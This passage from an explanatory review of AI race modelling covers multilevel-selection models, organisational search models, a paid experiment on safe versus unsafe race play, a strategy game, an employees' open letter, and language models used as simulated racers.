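A careful chief executive who is safe from dismissal still depends on dozens of teams that compete for computing power, staff and promotions. A government similarly depends on domestic AI firms that compete with each other. Because these teams and firms make their own choices, a modeller has to represent both the competition within each actor and the competition between actors.

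Biologists call this *multilevel selection*. A cancer cell, for example, multiplies faster than its neighbours but can kill the body they all live in.

### Competition within and between groups

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, describe a general model of this kind. The population consists of many groups. Each member either cooperates, at some cost to itself, or defects. Two kinds of event change the population:

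1. Within a group, a member reproduces and its copy replaces another member of the same group. Members with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and defectors always earn more than cooperators in their own group.
2. Between groups, a whole group makes a copy of itself that replaces another group. Groups with a higher average payoff do this more often. In human societies, one group might instead imitate another.

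The parameter λ measures how strong selection between groups is compared with selection within them. If λ is too low, every group ends up with nothing but defectors. Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ exceeds

λ* = θ × (π_D − π_C) / (*G*₁ − *G*₀),

where π_D − π_C is how much more a defector earns than a cooperator in a group of cooperators, *G*₁ is the average payoff in an all-cooperator group, and *G*₀ is the average payoff in an all-defector group. θ describes how rare nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. If groups start with every share of cooperators equally often, θ is 1 and 10% of groups have more than 90% cooperators. In the standard example with θ at 2, only 1% do, and the threshold doubles.

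The starting mix matters because defectors spread exponentially when they are rare. A group can remain nearly all cooperators for long only if it started extremely close to all cooperators, and the share of such groups shrinks at a rate of θ times the defectors' advantage. These groups also multiply faster than all-defector groups, by λ times the difference in average payoff. Cooperation survives if this growth advantage exceeds the rate at which their share shrinks.

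Just above the threshold, cooperation brings little benefit. The long-run average payoff is *G*₁ − (λ*/λ)(*G*₁ − *G*₀), so at twice the threshold it is halfway between the payoffs of all-defector and all-cooperator groups. It can never exceed *G*₁, even if a mixed group would do better. Cooney and colleagues show that if an all-cooperator group averages 0.4 and the best mixture, with 62.5% cooperators, averages 0.625, even extremely strong competition between groups leads to an average of only 0.4. They call this limit the "shadow of lower-level selection". With the simplest payoffs that fit these numbers, the groups end up with just 25% cooperators.

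A related result is that a strict standard for cooperators can do worse than a moderate one if members who ignore it gain too much. Suppose a member's payoff is its partner's effort multiplied by the difference between 10 and its own effort, and defectors make no effort. A group does best if everyone's effort is 5, which gives each member 25. But if λ equals θ, cooperators who make that much effort die out and the long-run payoff is 0. Cooperators who make an effort of 2.5 survive, and the long-run average payoff is 12.5, the highest possible at that strength of competition.

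The main pattern holds under at least one change to the rules. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) have groups compete in pairs, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. Cooperation again dies out when competition between groups is weak, and their numerical results suggest that the shadow remains. They also prove that if members face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and all-cooperator groups do best in the contests, any amount of competition between groups eventually leads to full cooperation.

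A network structure that helps cooperation inside an isolated group can hinder it when groups compete. In an isolated group where members copy successful neighbours, cooperation is easiest when each member has few neighbours. With three neighbours each, it can spread under one common copying rule if its benefit is more than three times its cost. If groups also compete, and λ is five times θ, the required ratio falls to 1.26, but it would be even lower, at 1.20, if members interacted with everyone in their group.

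### From groups to developers

Cooney and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying their model to an AI race requires further assumptions. The simplest approach is to treat each developer as a group and its teams as members. Teams that cut corners then gain on other teams within the same developer, while developers with fewer setbacks gain on rival developers.

For example, suppose a developer has ten teams. A careful team earns 100 in budget and credit, and a careless one earns 110. Each careless team adds an independent 5% chance of a setback that wipes out the whole developer's gains. If all ten teams are careless, the developer has a 60% chance of avoiding a setback, so its teams expect about 66 each, compared with 100 each if all are careful. The threshold λ* is then θ × 10/34, or about 0.29 if θ is 1.

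A shared setback hits all of a developer's teams equally, so a careless team stays 10% ahead of its careful colleagues whether or not a setback occurs. Sharing the setback only gives careful developers an advantage over careless ones.

If a setback instead hits only the team that caused it, a careless team expects 104.5 and a careful one gets 100. An all-careless developer then does better than an all-careful one, so competition between developers also favours carelessness. Whether the two levels conflict therefore depends on whether teams share setbacks.

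The 10% advantage is another assumption, because it depends on how the developer rewards its teams. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that organisations can encourage cooperation by rewarding groups instead of individuals, which ties each member's success to the group's. If the developer in the example paid every team the same share of its total earnings, carelessness would give a team no pay advantage, so others would have less reason to copy it. But sales and research teams may also want promotion or prestige, which are harder to share equally.

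Careful developers have a less obvious advantage against rivals. If developers copy those with higher expected earnings, the short race's threshold of 0.78 still applies. Suppose instead that a developer that suffers a setback goes out of business and is replaced by its rival, while a careless developer that avoids a setback replaces its careful rival. The threshold then falls to 0.5, and at a setback risk of 0.6 the careful developer wins 60% of these contests. Both rules are plausible for competition between groups, but at this risk only the second favors careful developers.

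The formulas above assume infinitely many groups, but the number of developers also matters. For a finite population in which members compete much faster than groups do, Cooney and colleagues find that the strength of group competition needed to favour cooperation is proportional to (*n* − 1)/(*m* − 2), where *m* is the number of groups and *n* is the number of members in each. With ten teams per developer, five developers need group competition about 33 times as strong as a hundred developers do. With two developers, the formula gives no finite threshold.

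If 60 teams form four developers instead of three, the factor falls from 19 to 7, which makes it easier for careful teams to spread. This seems to contradict the finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but extra developers increase risk mainly because a single prize becomes harder to win as competitors join, and the nested model has no such prize. Smaller groups also do not always help cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* reports simulations in which dividing 120 individuals into groups increased cooperation when its benefit was low, reduced it when the benefit was intermediate, and made no difference when the benefit was high.

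A further assumption is that careless teams contribute nothing that careful teams need. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* describes a two-level model in which cheaters can be essential for the long-term survival of cooperators. Something similar could happen in a developer whose fast product teams fund slower safety research. A modeller who gives every careful team the same fixed income would miss this effect.

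### Units that search separately

In the nested model, members copy what already works. Organisation researchers often use the *NKCS framework* to model units that look for new solutions instead. Each unit makes *N* decisions, and the value of each decision depends on *K* other decisions in the same unit and on *C* decisions in each of *S* other units.

*Controlling replication via the belief system in multi-unit organizations* (Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall, 2022) applies it to an organisation with five units, such as the branches of a retail chain. Each unit makes four yes-or-no decisions. In one version, the value of a decision depends only on the four decisions in its own unit. In the other, *K*, *C* and *S* are all 2, so the value depends on the decision itself, two others in its unit and four in other units. Those seven decisions have 128 possible combinations, and the program gives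 each a random value between 0 and 1.

In every period, each unit considers switching one randomly chosen decision and makes the switch if it prefers the result. It assumes that the other units will not change anything, although they are considering switches at the same time. A switch that looked like an improvement may therefore make things worse once the others have made theirs. In the linked version, a switch affects the value of seven decisions, and the unit ignores the effect on the four that belong to other units.

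Suppose a training team shortens its test runs and its performance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the product release team's performance falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The training team keeps the change because it looks only at its own result.

Units may also want to conform. Khodzhimatov and colleagues measure conformity by how closely a unit's decisions match those it has seen other units make in the last 50 periods. They compare networks in which information flows one way, such as a star in which one unit informs the rest, with networks in which units learn from each other. They run each version 1,000 times, with 500 periods per run.

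If units care only about conformity, they all behave identically in the one-way networks. If they weigh performance and conformity equally, two-way networks lead to more similar behaviour in the long run. Performance is also better in two-way networks, because the central unit in a one-way network learns nothing from the others. With links between units, behaviour becomes more similar in the two-way ring than in the star after 50 periods. That timing is weak evidence about real organisations, because the formula gives conformity no weight until the 50-period memory is full.

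Applying these findings to an AI developer requires care. In the model, the same decisions have similar results in different units, with a correlation of 0.9. This makes sense for shops, but a safety team and a sales team have less reason to copy each other. The model's random values are also unrelated to safety, so a unit that ignores the others is not systematically reckless, and conformity could spread a careless practice as easily as a careful one. Finally, the organisation has no rivals, so the model covers only competition and coordination inside an actor.

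A race version would need several such organisations and decisions with a known effect on speed and risk. It could then test whether careful teams stay careful when the value of their work depends on what other teams do. The modeller would also have to decide how often teams reorganise. In *Interactions between the individual and the group level in organizations*, Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch (2022) simulate 30 specialists who learn and periodically form new groups. In their simulation, too much learning and regrouping can reduce performance significantly.

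### Staff who leave and found a rival

Groups in the nested model keep the same number of members, and nobody leaves to start a new group. But AI developers can split, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

A split might help the careful teams. If five of the ten teams in the earlier example are careful and five are careless, the developer has a 77% chance of avoiding a setback, so careful teams expect about 77 and careless teams about 85. If the careful teams leave to found their own developer and can still earn 100 each, their expected payoff rises to 100. The careless teams still expect 85, because they face the same risk from each other as before. The figures would be the same if the careless teams left instead.

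The split protects the careful teams from their former colleagues' setbacks and stops carelessness from spreading among them through internal promotion. It also makes one developer clearly more careful than the other, a difference that competition between developers can act on. But the probability of a setback somewhere remains 23%, so people outside both developers are no safer. The calculation also ignores the extra competitor that the split adds to the race.

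This benefit depends on who leaves. In *Modelling spatial patterns of economic activity in the Netherlands* (2012), the probability of a spin-off depends on the firm's size, and a spin-off can range from one employee to a whole division. A rule in which people leave because they disagree about safety would separate careful teams from careless ones almost by definition, while a spin-off that took a random mixture of teams would do much less to separate them.

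In *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, Glance, Hogg and Huberman instead use low output as the trigger. Employees share their firm's output equally, so each is tempted to let others do the work. They leave if output per employee falls too low, and a small fraction of those who leave start new firms. Managers also invite competitors' employees to join them, and those employees accept if the inviting firm is productive enough. Managers must therefore decide whether to pay to train employees whom a rival may hire.

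The simulations link high productivity with low turnover, but chance also affects whether an industry solves both problems. Safety training could create the same dilemma for AI developers. A developer pays to train its staff well, but a rival that hires them gets part of the benefit. Their move might still be good for the race as a whole if the new employer lets them use what they learned.

Frequent movement between groups can undo the separation that a split creates. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016) simulates groups that sometimes divide when they grow too large, after which one group in the population dies. With ten groups of at most ten members each and no movement between them, cooperation is favoured if its benefit is at least 1.59 times its cost. The required ratio rises to 2.18 if new members move to a random group with the same probability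 as an oversized group divides.

The required ratio also depends on the rule for which group dies. Without movement, it is 1.59 when weaker groups are more likely to die and 2.25 when all groups are equally likely to die. With only three groups, the figures are 4.3 and 11. A modeller who lets failing developers survive on government support would therefore weaken one of the mechanisms that favour careful teams.

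Movement can also help cooperation. *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2012) finds that it does so within a narrow range of rates. In *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025), movement helps only when it responds to conditions inside the group, and too much of it removes the benefit. An AI-race model should therefore vary both how often staff move and what makes them move.

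### Firms inside a country

The same structure applies one level up, with firms as the units and countries as the groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes competitive pressure on firms and also on governments, which may hesitate to require precautions if they think other countries will not require them. A limited search found no published AI-race model that places competing firms inside competing states.

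Selection between groups is a poor guide here, because a race between the United States and China has only two groups. A government can also restrain its own members directly, which groups in the nested model cannot do.

Gan's model of laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe can illustrate the effect of national control. Suppose two countries have two equal laboratories each, and the other values are the same as in Gan's main example. A laboratory acting independently accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least 12%. If each government makes its two laboratories maximise their combined payoff, the race is between two countries instead of four laboratories, and the required reduction falls to about 4%. A rule covering both countries would also remove the rivalry between them and lower the required reduction to 0.25%.

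This calculation assumes that governments care only about their laboratories' payoffs. A government that also wants military superiority might use the same control to speed up its laboratories.

Firms could also weaken the rivalry by sharing what they learn. Gan finds that if every laboratory publishes its findings on AI capabilities immediately, they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, since none can get ahead and each bears the full danger of its own research. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and open publication helps foreign rivals. A country whose laboratories shared findings only with each other would still have reason to race against the other country.

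A government's control over firms also affects what it can promise abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a pause in which countries declare their computing power and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Each country still has an incentive to advance secretly, so the agreement holds only while the other country has time to respond. If a firm evades its government's limits, the rival country may mistake this for a deliberate breach. A model that treats each country as one player cannot represent that mistake.

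A model should also allow governments' degree of control to change during the race. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that their ability to restrain AI development depends on choices made now, because some developments that weaken it are hard to reverse. It recommends tracking AI hardware and keeping the supply chain concentrated. In a simulation, a government's chance of enforcing a limit could fall as computing power spreads to more firms. A state that waits for clear evidence of danger might then no longer be able to make its firms play Safe.

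## Fitting the models to human behaviour and real organisations

Modellers have had to invent most of the numbers needed to simulate a divided actor, such as a safety faction's share of influence or a government's chance of enforcing a limit on its firms. The race game between unitary actors has somewhat better evidence, because Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play it.

### A race between paid participants

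Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company in one race against another participant. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Between rounds, participants saw both players' moves, earnings, positions and accumulated risk.

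The speeds and round payoffs were the same as in the basic game, and the winner received 100 points, worth £2. The winner's risk of a setback was the share of rounds it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If a setback occurred, the winner lost everything it had earned in the race.

Before collecting data, the experimenters registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and that their general attitude to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 55.8% of the time on average at 0.6 and 56.4% at 0.9. The experimenters measured attitude to risk by having participants choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss for 2 or 70. These choices did not predict Unsafe play at either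 risk level.

The experimenters added the 0.1 condition later, after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. Their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk, and Unsafe play was indeed higher there, at 64.0%. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the reported averages and the regressions agree that Unsafe was most common at 0.1.)

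This difference is uncertain. The tests that found it gave p-values just under 0.05 and treated the two members of each pair as independent, although they had been reacting to each other. The three conditions also ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants at a maximum risk of 0.1, 23% at 0.6 and 43% at 0.9. In a regression that accounts for pairs, nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between 0.1 and the higher risks are no longer statistically significant. Raising the maximum risk from 0.1 to 0.9 may therefore have reduced Unsafe play by about eight percentage points, or it may have had no effect.

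### What predicted Unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not preregistered. The table compares their main regression with their preregistered mixed-effects regression, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play Unsafe. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe is more likely. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

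| Predictor of playing Unsafe | Main regression | Registered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.61 (0.19) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.19 (0.19) | −0.62 (0.15) |
| Each step ahead, after both played Safe | −0.30 (0.15) | −0.29 (0.15) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if own last move was Unsafe | +0.47 (0.18) | +0.35 (0.20) |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.22 (0.12) | Not included |
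| Preference for riskier gambles | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.03) |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. For example, a participant who has just played Safe and is level with the rival might have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next if the rival has also just played Safe. If the rival has just played Unsafe instead, this chance rises to 65% in the main regression, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 73%. In the registered regression it rises only to 57%, and the interval just includes no effect.

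The gap plausibly arises because, when two players who like Unsafe are paired, each one's moves will match the other's last move even if neither is responding. Giving each pair its own baseline removes this coincidence, but it may also remove some of the real influence that players have on each other over several rounds. The effect of the rival's last move is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

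The evidence on race position, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. After both players have played Safe, being one step behind instead of level raises a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 57%, with an interval that starts at almost exactly 50%. But the direction reverses after a participant has played Unsafe. In a model without separate effects for each combination of moves, the coefficient for being ahead is +0.11, so leaders were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe. This is partly because playing Unsafe puts people ahead, so position is a result of Unsafe play as well as a possible cause.

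An experimenter could separate the two by delaying randomly chosen players by half a step. Including people who develop a technology without a rival would also help. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they never varied the competition itself, so their experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play competition caused. Their main regression also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. Its pseudo-*R*², a rough measure of fit, is 0.04, where 0.2 to 0.4 would be excellent.

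### How much noise the model needs

Fernández Domingos and Han then compared these results with their evolutionary model. Its four strategies are Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival. With strong selection (β = 2), the model predicts that unsafe play is very common up to a maximum risk of about 0.6 and drops sharply to almost nothing above it, but the participants showed no such drop.

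The experimenters' reference setting is a selection strength of β = 2 and a mutation rate of μ = 0.02. They got a better fit by fixing μ at 0.05 and reducing β to 0.01. At β = 2, a player almost always copies someone who earns 10 points more. At β = 0.01, the probability of copying that person is 52.5%, and a gap of 100 points, the size of the whole prize, raises it only to 73%.

Near-random copying alone doesn't remove a sharp threshold, because a small bias can accumulate over many rounds of copying. Suppose a population of 100 has only two strategies, and one always earns a fixed number of points more than the other. The table shows the approximate average share of the population that uses the better strategy in the long run.

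| Setting | 1 point better | 10 points better | 50 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, μ = 0.02 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| β = 0.01, μ = 0.05 | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| β = 0.01, mutation extremely rare | 73% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If mutation is extremely rare, weak selection still produces a fairly sharp change. At the fitted setting, however, random choices keep interrupting the slow spread of the better strategy. A regulation that turned a 10-point advantage for Unsafe into a 10-point advantage for Safe would then raise Safe play from about 30% to 70%, instead of from 1% to 99%. The incentive would still change direction at the boundaries of the dilemma zone, but crossing one would change behaviour only partly.

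Noise also shrinks the differences between ways of resolving a developer's internal disagreements. In the earlier example, two factions put the setback risk at 0.6 and 0.9, and averaging their probabilities led to Unsafe while averaging their odds led to Safe. With the noise implied by β = 0.01, the developer would play Safe 49% of the time under the first method and 50% under the second. Switching from a veto for the speed faction to a veto for the safety faction would raise the chance of Safe only from 45% to 53%. Large organisations may well decide less erratically than people playing for £2, but a modeller would need evidence of this before relying on results that depend on a small difference near a threshold.

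### Limits of fitting after the fact

In this experiment, the fitted β summarises how weakly behaviour followed payoffs, whatever the reason. It does not measure how participants copied each other. Each participant played one race and never saw what other pairs earned, so they could not imitate players in other pairs who had done well.

The value of β also depends on the mutation rate that the experimenters chose. In the two-strategy example, β = 0.066 with μ = 0.25 gives the same 70% share as β = 0.01 with μ = 0.05. The higher mutation rate is plausible. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) estimated both quantities from people's decisions to change strategy in a laboratory game, and found random switching rates of 0.28 for cooperators and 0.25 for defectors. Its estimates of β were 0.67 and 0.99, but these cannot be transferred directly to the race because they apply to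 that game's payoffs. Defectors were also more reluctant than cooperators to switch when both strategies had equal payoffs. The race model omits this difference, since its players use the same copying rule whatever their current strategy.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared the race model with only three numbers, the median frequency of Unsafe play at each of three risk levels, after using the same experiment to decide which strategies to include. A much simpler model, in which everyone plays Unsafe 58% of the time regardless of risk, comes within six percentage points of the average at all three levels. A good fit therefore shows that the race model's four strategies can produce roughly the right pattern, but not that people used them.

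The 0.1 condition was closer to a real test, because the prediction came before the data. A stronger test would keep β at 0.01 and μ at 0.05 and predict behaviour in a new situation, such as a race of 30 rounds. If the constant 58% did just as well there, the strategies would not have improved the prediction.

### Teams in "Intelligence Rising"

People in the experiment played alone, but players of the role-playing game "Intelligence Rising" work in teams. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes the game and draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

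In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting. Most strikingly, no team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns, although many players knew a good deal about AI risk. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, and those games often ended better. But agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them.

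The players' refusal to wait is suggestive, but it may partly result from the game ending. A company that deploys in the final turn never faces the consequences, and its players have spent several hours working towards deployment. Someone could test this by continuing some games for several turns after deployment, without telling the players in advance when the game will end.

The games also contain divisions within countries. American companies hid actions from their government much more often than Chinese ones did. The players representing China's government and its technology company usually sat together and planned as one, although nobody had told them to. But the players came mostly from Europe and North America, so their behaviour may reflect Western ideas of China more than China itself. It may therefore be a poor basis for modelling China as a unitary actor and only the United States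 with sub-units.

Other divisions came from the rules. The American government faced an election every two turns (four years in the game), and the facilitator rolled dice to decide the result. Attempts to nationalise an American company could require an extra check representing opposition in Congress. These rules guaranteed some disruption, but the players chose how to respond. New presidents from the other party often abandoned earlier agreements, which gives some support to including leadership changes in a model. However, the facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties.

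The evidence consists mainly of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most games involved people who worked in AI, were training to do so or had a strong interest in its risks. The designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Modellers can therefore use the games to find behaviour worth modelling, but not to estimate how likely a real government is to break an agreement.

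### What the employees' letter measures

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

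These numbers don't measure the size of a safety faction, because signing doesn't set employees apart from their leaders. The signatories clearly disagree with developing AI as fast as possible whatever happens, but they include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the aim, while Meta declined to comment.

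The signatories also disagree with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee signed although he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. An OpenAI researcher signed without knowing what form the tools should take. A model that put all signatories into one faction with one estimate of the risk would misrepresent both of these people.

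More fundamentally, we cannot infer from a signature which move the signatory would choose for their company today. Signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down, not for their own company to slow down alone. A unitary developer in the dilemma zone would also sign a request for a tool that made both developers play Safe, but it would play Unsafe until the tool existed.

The number of signatories does not measure their influence. A thousand researchers may have less say over a launch than one executive with a veto. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI was more informative about influence, because the staff got something the board had refused them. A modeller could divide the number of signatories at each company by the size of its workforce to estimate what share of staff will publicly support coordination, but would need other data to estimate how much influence those people have over decisions.

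### Separating factions from a single decision-maker

Greater risk-taking by developers that are behind would not confirm the earlier example, in which a speed faction gains influence at such moments, because people deciding alone may react in the same way. One can even fit that faction model to the participants in the experiment by drawing the faction in charge at random each round, so that the chance of Unsafe equals the speed faction's share of influence. If that chance is assumed to be 50% when the players are level and have both just played Safe, the main regression implies that the speed faction's share rises to 57% when a participant falls one step behind. The model would fit that comparison perfectly, even though the participants had no factions.

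To distinguish the explanations, researchers need a change that affects internal politics without affecting the race. They could have teams of three play the same game, give every member the same information about the risk, and vary who has the final say. Some teams might vote, while in others one member could veto Unsafe. The experimenters could also transfer the veto to another member partway through the game. A unitary actor with a stable view of the risk would have no reason to change its move at that point. If the teams changed their moves, the experimenters could measure the transfer's effect.

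Such an experiment would be expensive. The difference of eight percentage points between maximum risks of 0.1 and 0.6 was about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size between two decision rules, researchers would need roughly 135 teams per rule, or about 800 people in total. They would need more than that in practice because teams in the same race influence each other.

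Company records could help too, if researchers could get them. Suppose a company's safety staff objected to 20 planned launches and the company delayed 15. Perhaps the staff had great influence, or perhaps the chief executive saw the same dangers and would have delayed those launches anyway. Researchers would learn more from cases where the chief executive wanted to launch and the safety staff did not. Even these could mislead, since staff who expect to lose may not bother to object. Researchers would therefore need to know what each side wanted before the argument began, as well as who won it.

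## Language models as the simulated players

Language models are a cheap substitute for the 800 or so people that an experiment with teams would need. A researcher can describe the race to a model such as GPT or Claude, ask for a move, and repeat this thousands of times. Language models can also argue and bargain in words, unlike the players in an evolutionary model. It is much less clear whether their moves reveal anything about real developers or states.

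### From written rules to prompts

In the basic race game, a player's rule fits into one sentence. Conditionally Safe, for example, starts with Safe and then copies the rival. When a language model replaces the rule, the program describes the state of the race in a *prompt*, the text that the model responds to. The prompt might include "This is round 4. Your rival is half a step ahead and has just played Unsafe." The model replies in words, and the program looks for a move in the reply and updates positions and payoffs. The new positions go into the next prompt, so a single misunderstanding can affect the rest of the race.

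When language models act as the players, the modeller no longer has to choose a short menu of strategies. Limiting players to such a menu caused some of the problems in the basic game. However, anyone can work out what a fixed strategy such as Conditionally Safe will do in a situation that nobody has simulated, while the only way to find out what a language model will do is to prompt it, and its response may depend on the wording of the prompt or the version of the model. The modeller's assumptions remain in the prompt and the training data, where they are harder to see.

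In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by asking a model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code, so that people can read and test the strategy before it is used in a game. The prompts ask for either a Selfish or a Collective strategy, and the three games involve shared resources and joint efforts, not races. Models and attitudes then spread through a simulated population of 512 users by the same copying rule as in the basic race game.

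Users with Collective strategies ended up as 18% to 56% of the population in groups of four, depending on the game, but only 9% to 19% in groups of 64, where the population also did much worse overall. Part of this difference comes from the payoffs. In one game, contributions double in value and everyone shares the result equally, so a player gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

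The same instruction also produced quite different strategies from different models. In that game, Collective strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 39%, averaged over every possible history of a short game.

### Can a model follow the race?

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, puts language models into the race that Fernández Domingos and Han, two of its authors, used with human players. The authors call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

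Before interpreting any moves, they checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. They collected 685 of its answers to questions about the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
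| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could usually identify how far each move takes a company, but usually failed to work out the new state of the race after a move. It did better on questions that included a worked calculation, with 75.6% accuracy compared with 52.1% on questions without one.

In 30 races, the researchers helped the model with the arithmetic by adding a card that showed the immediate consequences of each move. The model's average payoff stayed at about 42. It played Unsafe 60.8% of the time with the card and 52.0% without it, though the margins of error overlap.

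The model's play also changed when the moves had different names. The researchers told the game as several stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from a plain, abstract version when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe under the same rules. The largest difference between a story and the plain version was 34 percentage points.

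The authors warn against reading much into this test. They switched the letters between alternate repetitions, so they cannot fully separate the effects of the letters and the repetition. The model also failed the comprehension test for these versions, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time. Its moves therefore show that it was sensitive to the prompt, but not that it understood the game and changed its strategy.

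All these tests used one small model. Stronger models may track a race far better. The audit did not include the seven models in the main comparison, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

### How seven models raced

Over the first five rounds, the rate of playing Unsafe was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The rate for people was 56%.

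GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on this measure, but it did not play much like them. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's moves.

The study compared whole sequences of moves by using an algorithm to group 760 records of the first five rounds, 340 from people and 60 from each model. The algorithm found eleven recurring patterns and left 13% of the records ungrouped. All eleven patterns occurred among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into just three, and nearly all of the two Claude models' records fell into two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted no pattern.

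The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding more variety among people. A pattern that 2% of players follow would almost certainly appear in the 340 human records, but would have only a 70% chance of appearing in a model's 60. Each model also raced against copies of itself, while people raced against strangers with different habits. Still, the smaller sample seems unlikely to explain why three patterns cover 95% of a model's records.

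Models also responded to risk in different ways. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each maximum setback risk. The figures for people exclude the first round, and those for models come from ten races at each risk level.

| Player | Maximum risk 0.1 | Maximum risk 0.6 | Maximum risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, reference setting | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
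| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was careful at every level. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This resembles the sudden switch in the evolutionary model, but Claude played Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it switched at a risk below 0.6 rather than above it. A researcher who used only one of these language models could therefore conclude that risk has no effect, a gradual effect or a decisive one.

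Using language models in place of people may pose a more general problem. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that the models are less averse to losses than people are and give less weight to future rewards. Both differences matter in a race where the main reason to play Safe is a possible loss at the end.

Another 180 pilot races had three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%, so neither showed a steady effect of group size. Adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt. These pilots therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was far higher than its 54% against a single rival, but the pilots included no matching two-player races, so the prompt could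 also explain the increase.

### Executives made of prompts

The simplest way to build a divided developer from language models is to give each member a *persona*, a description in the prompt such as a cautious head of safety or an ambitious chief executive. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested personas at six levels of risk tolerance, from very risk-averse to very willing to take risks, but only for an executive who was the company's sole decision-maker.

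Moving from the first step to the last raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, two of which were not in the main comparison. But attitude to risk hardly predicted Unsafe play among people, so a persona in these races works more like an instruction than like a person's temperament.

Personas changed how GPT-5-nano's play varied with its position in the race. The table shows how often it played Unsafe in races of three to five companies. Companies tied for first place count as leaders.

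| Description of the executive | Leader | Middle | Last |
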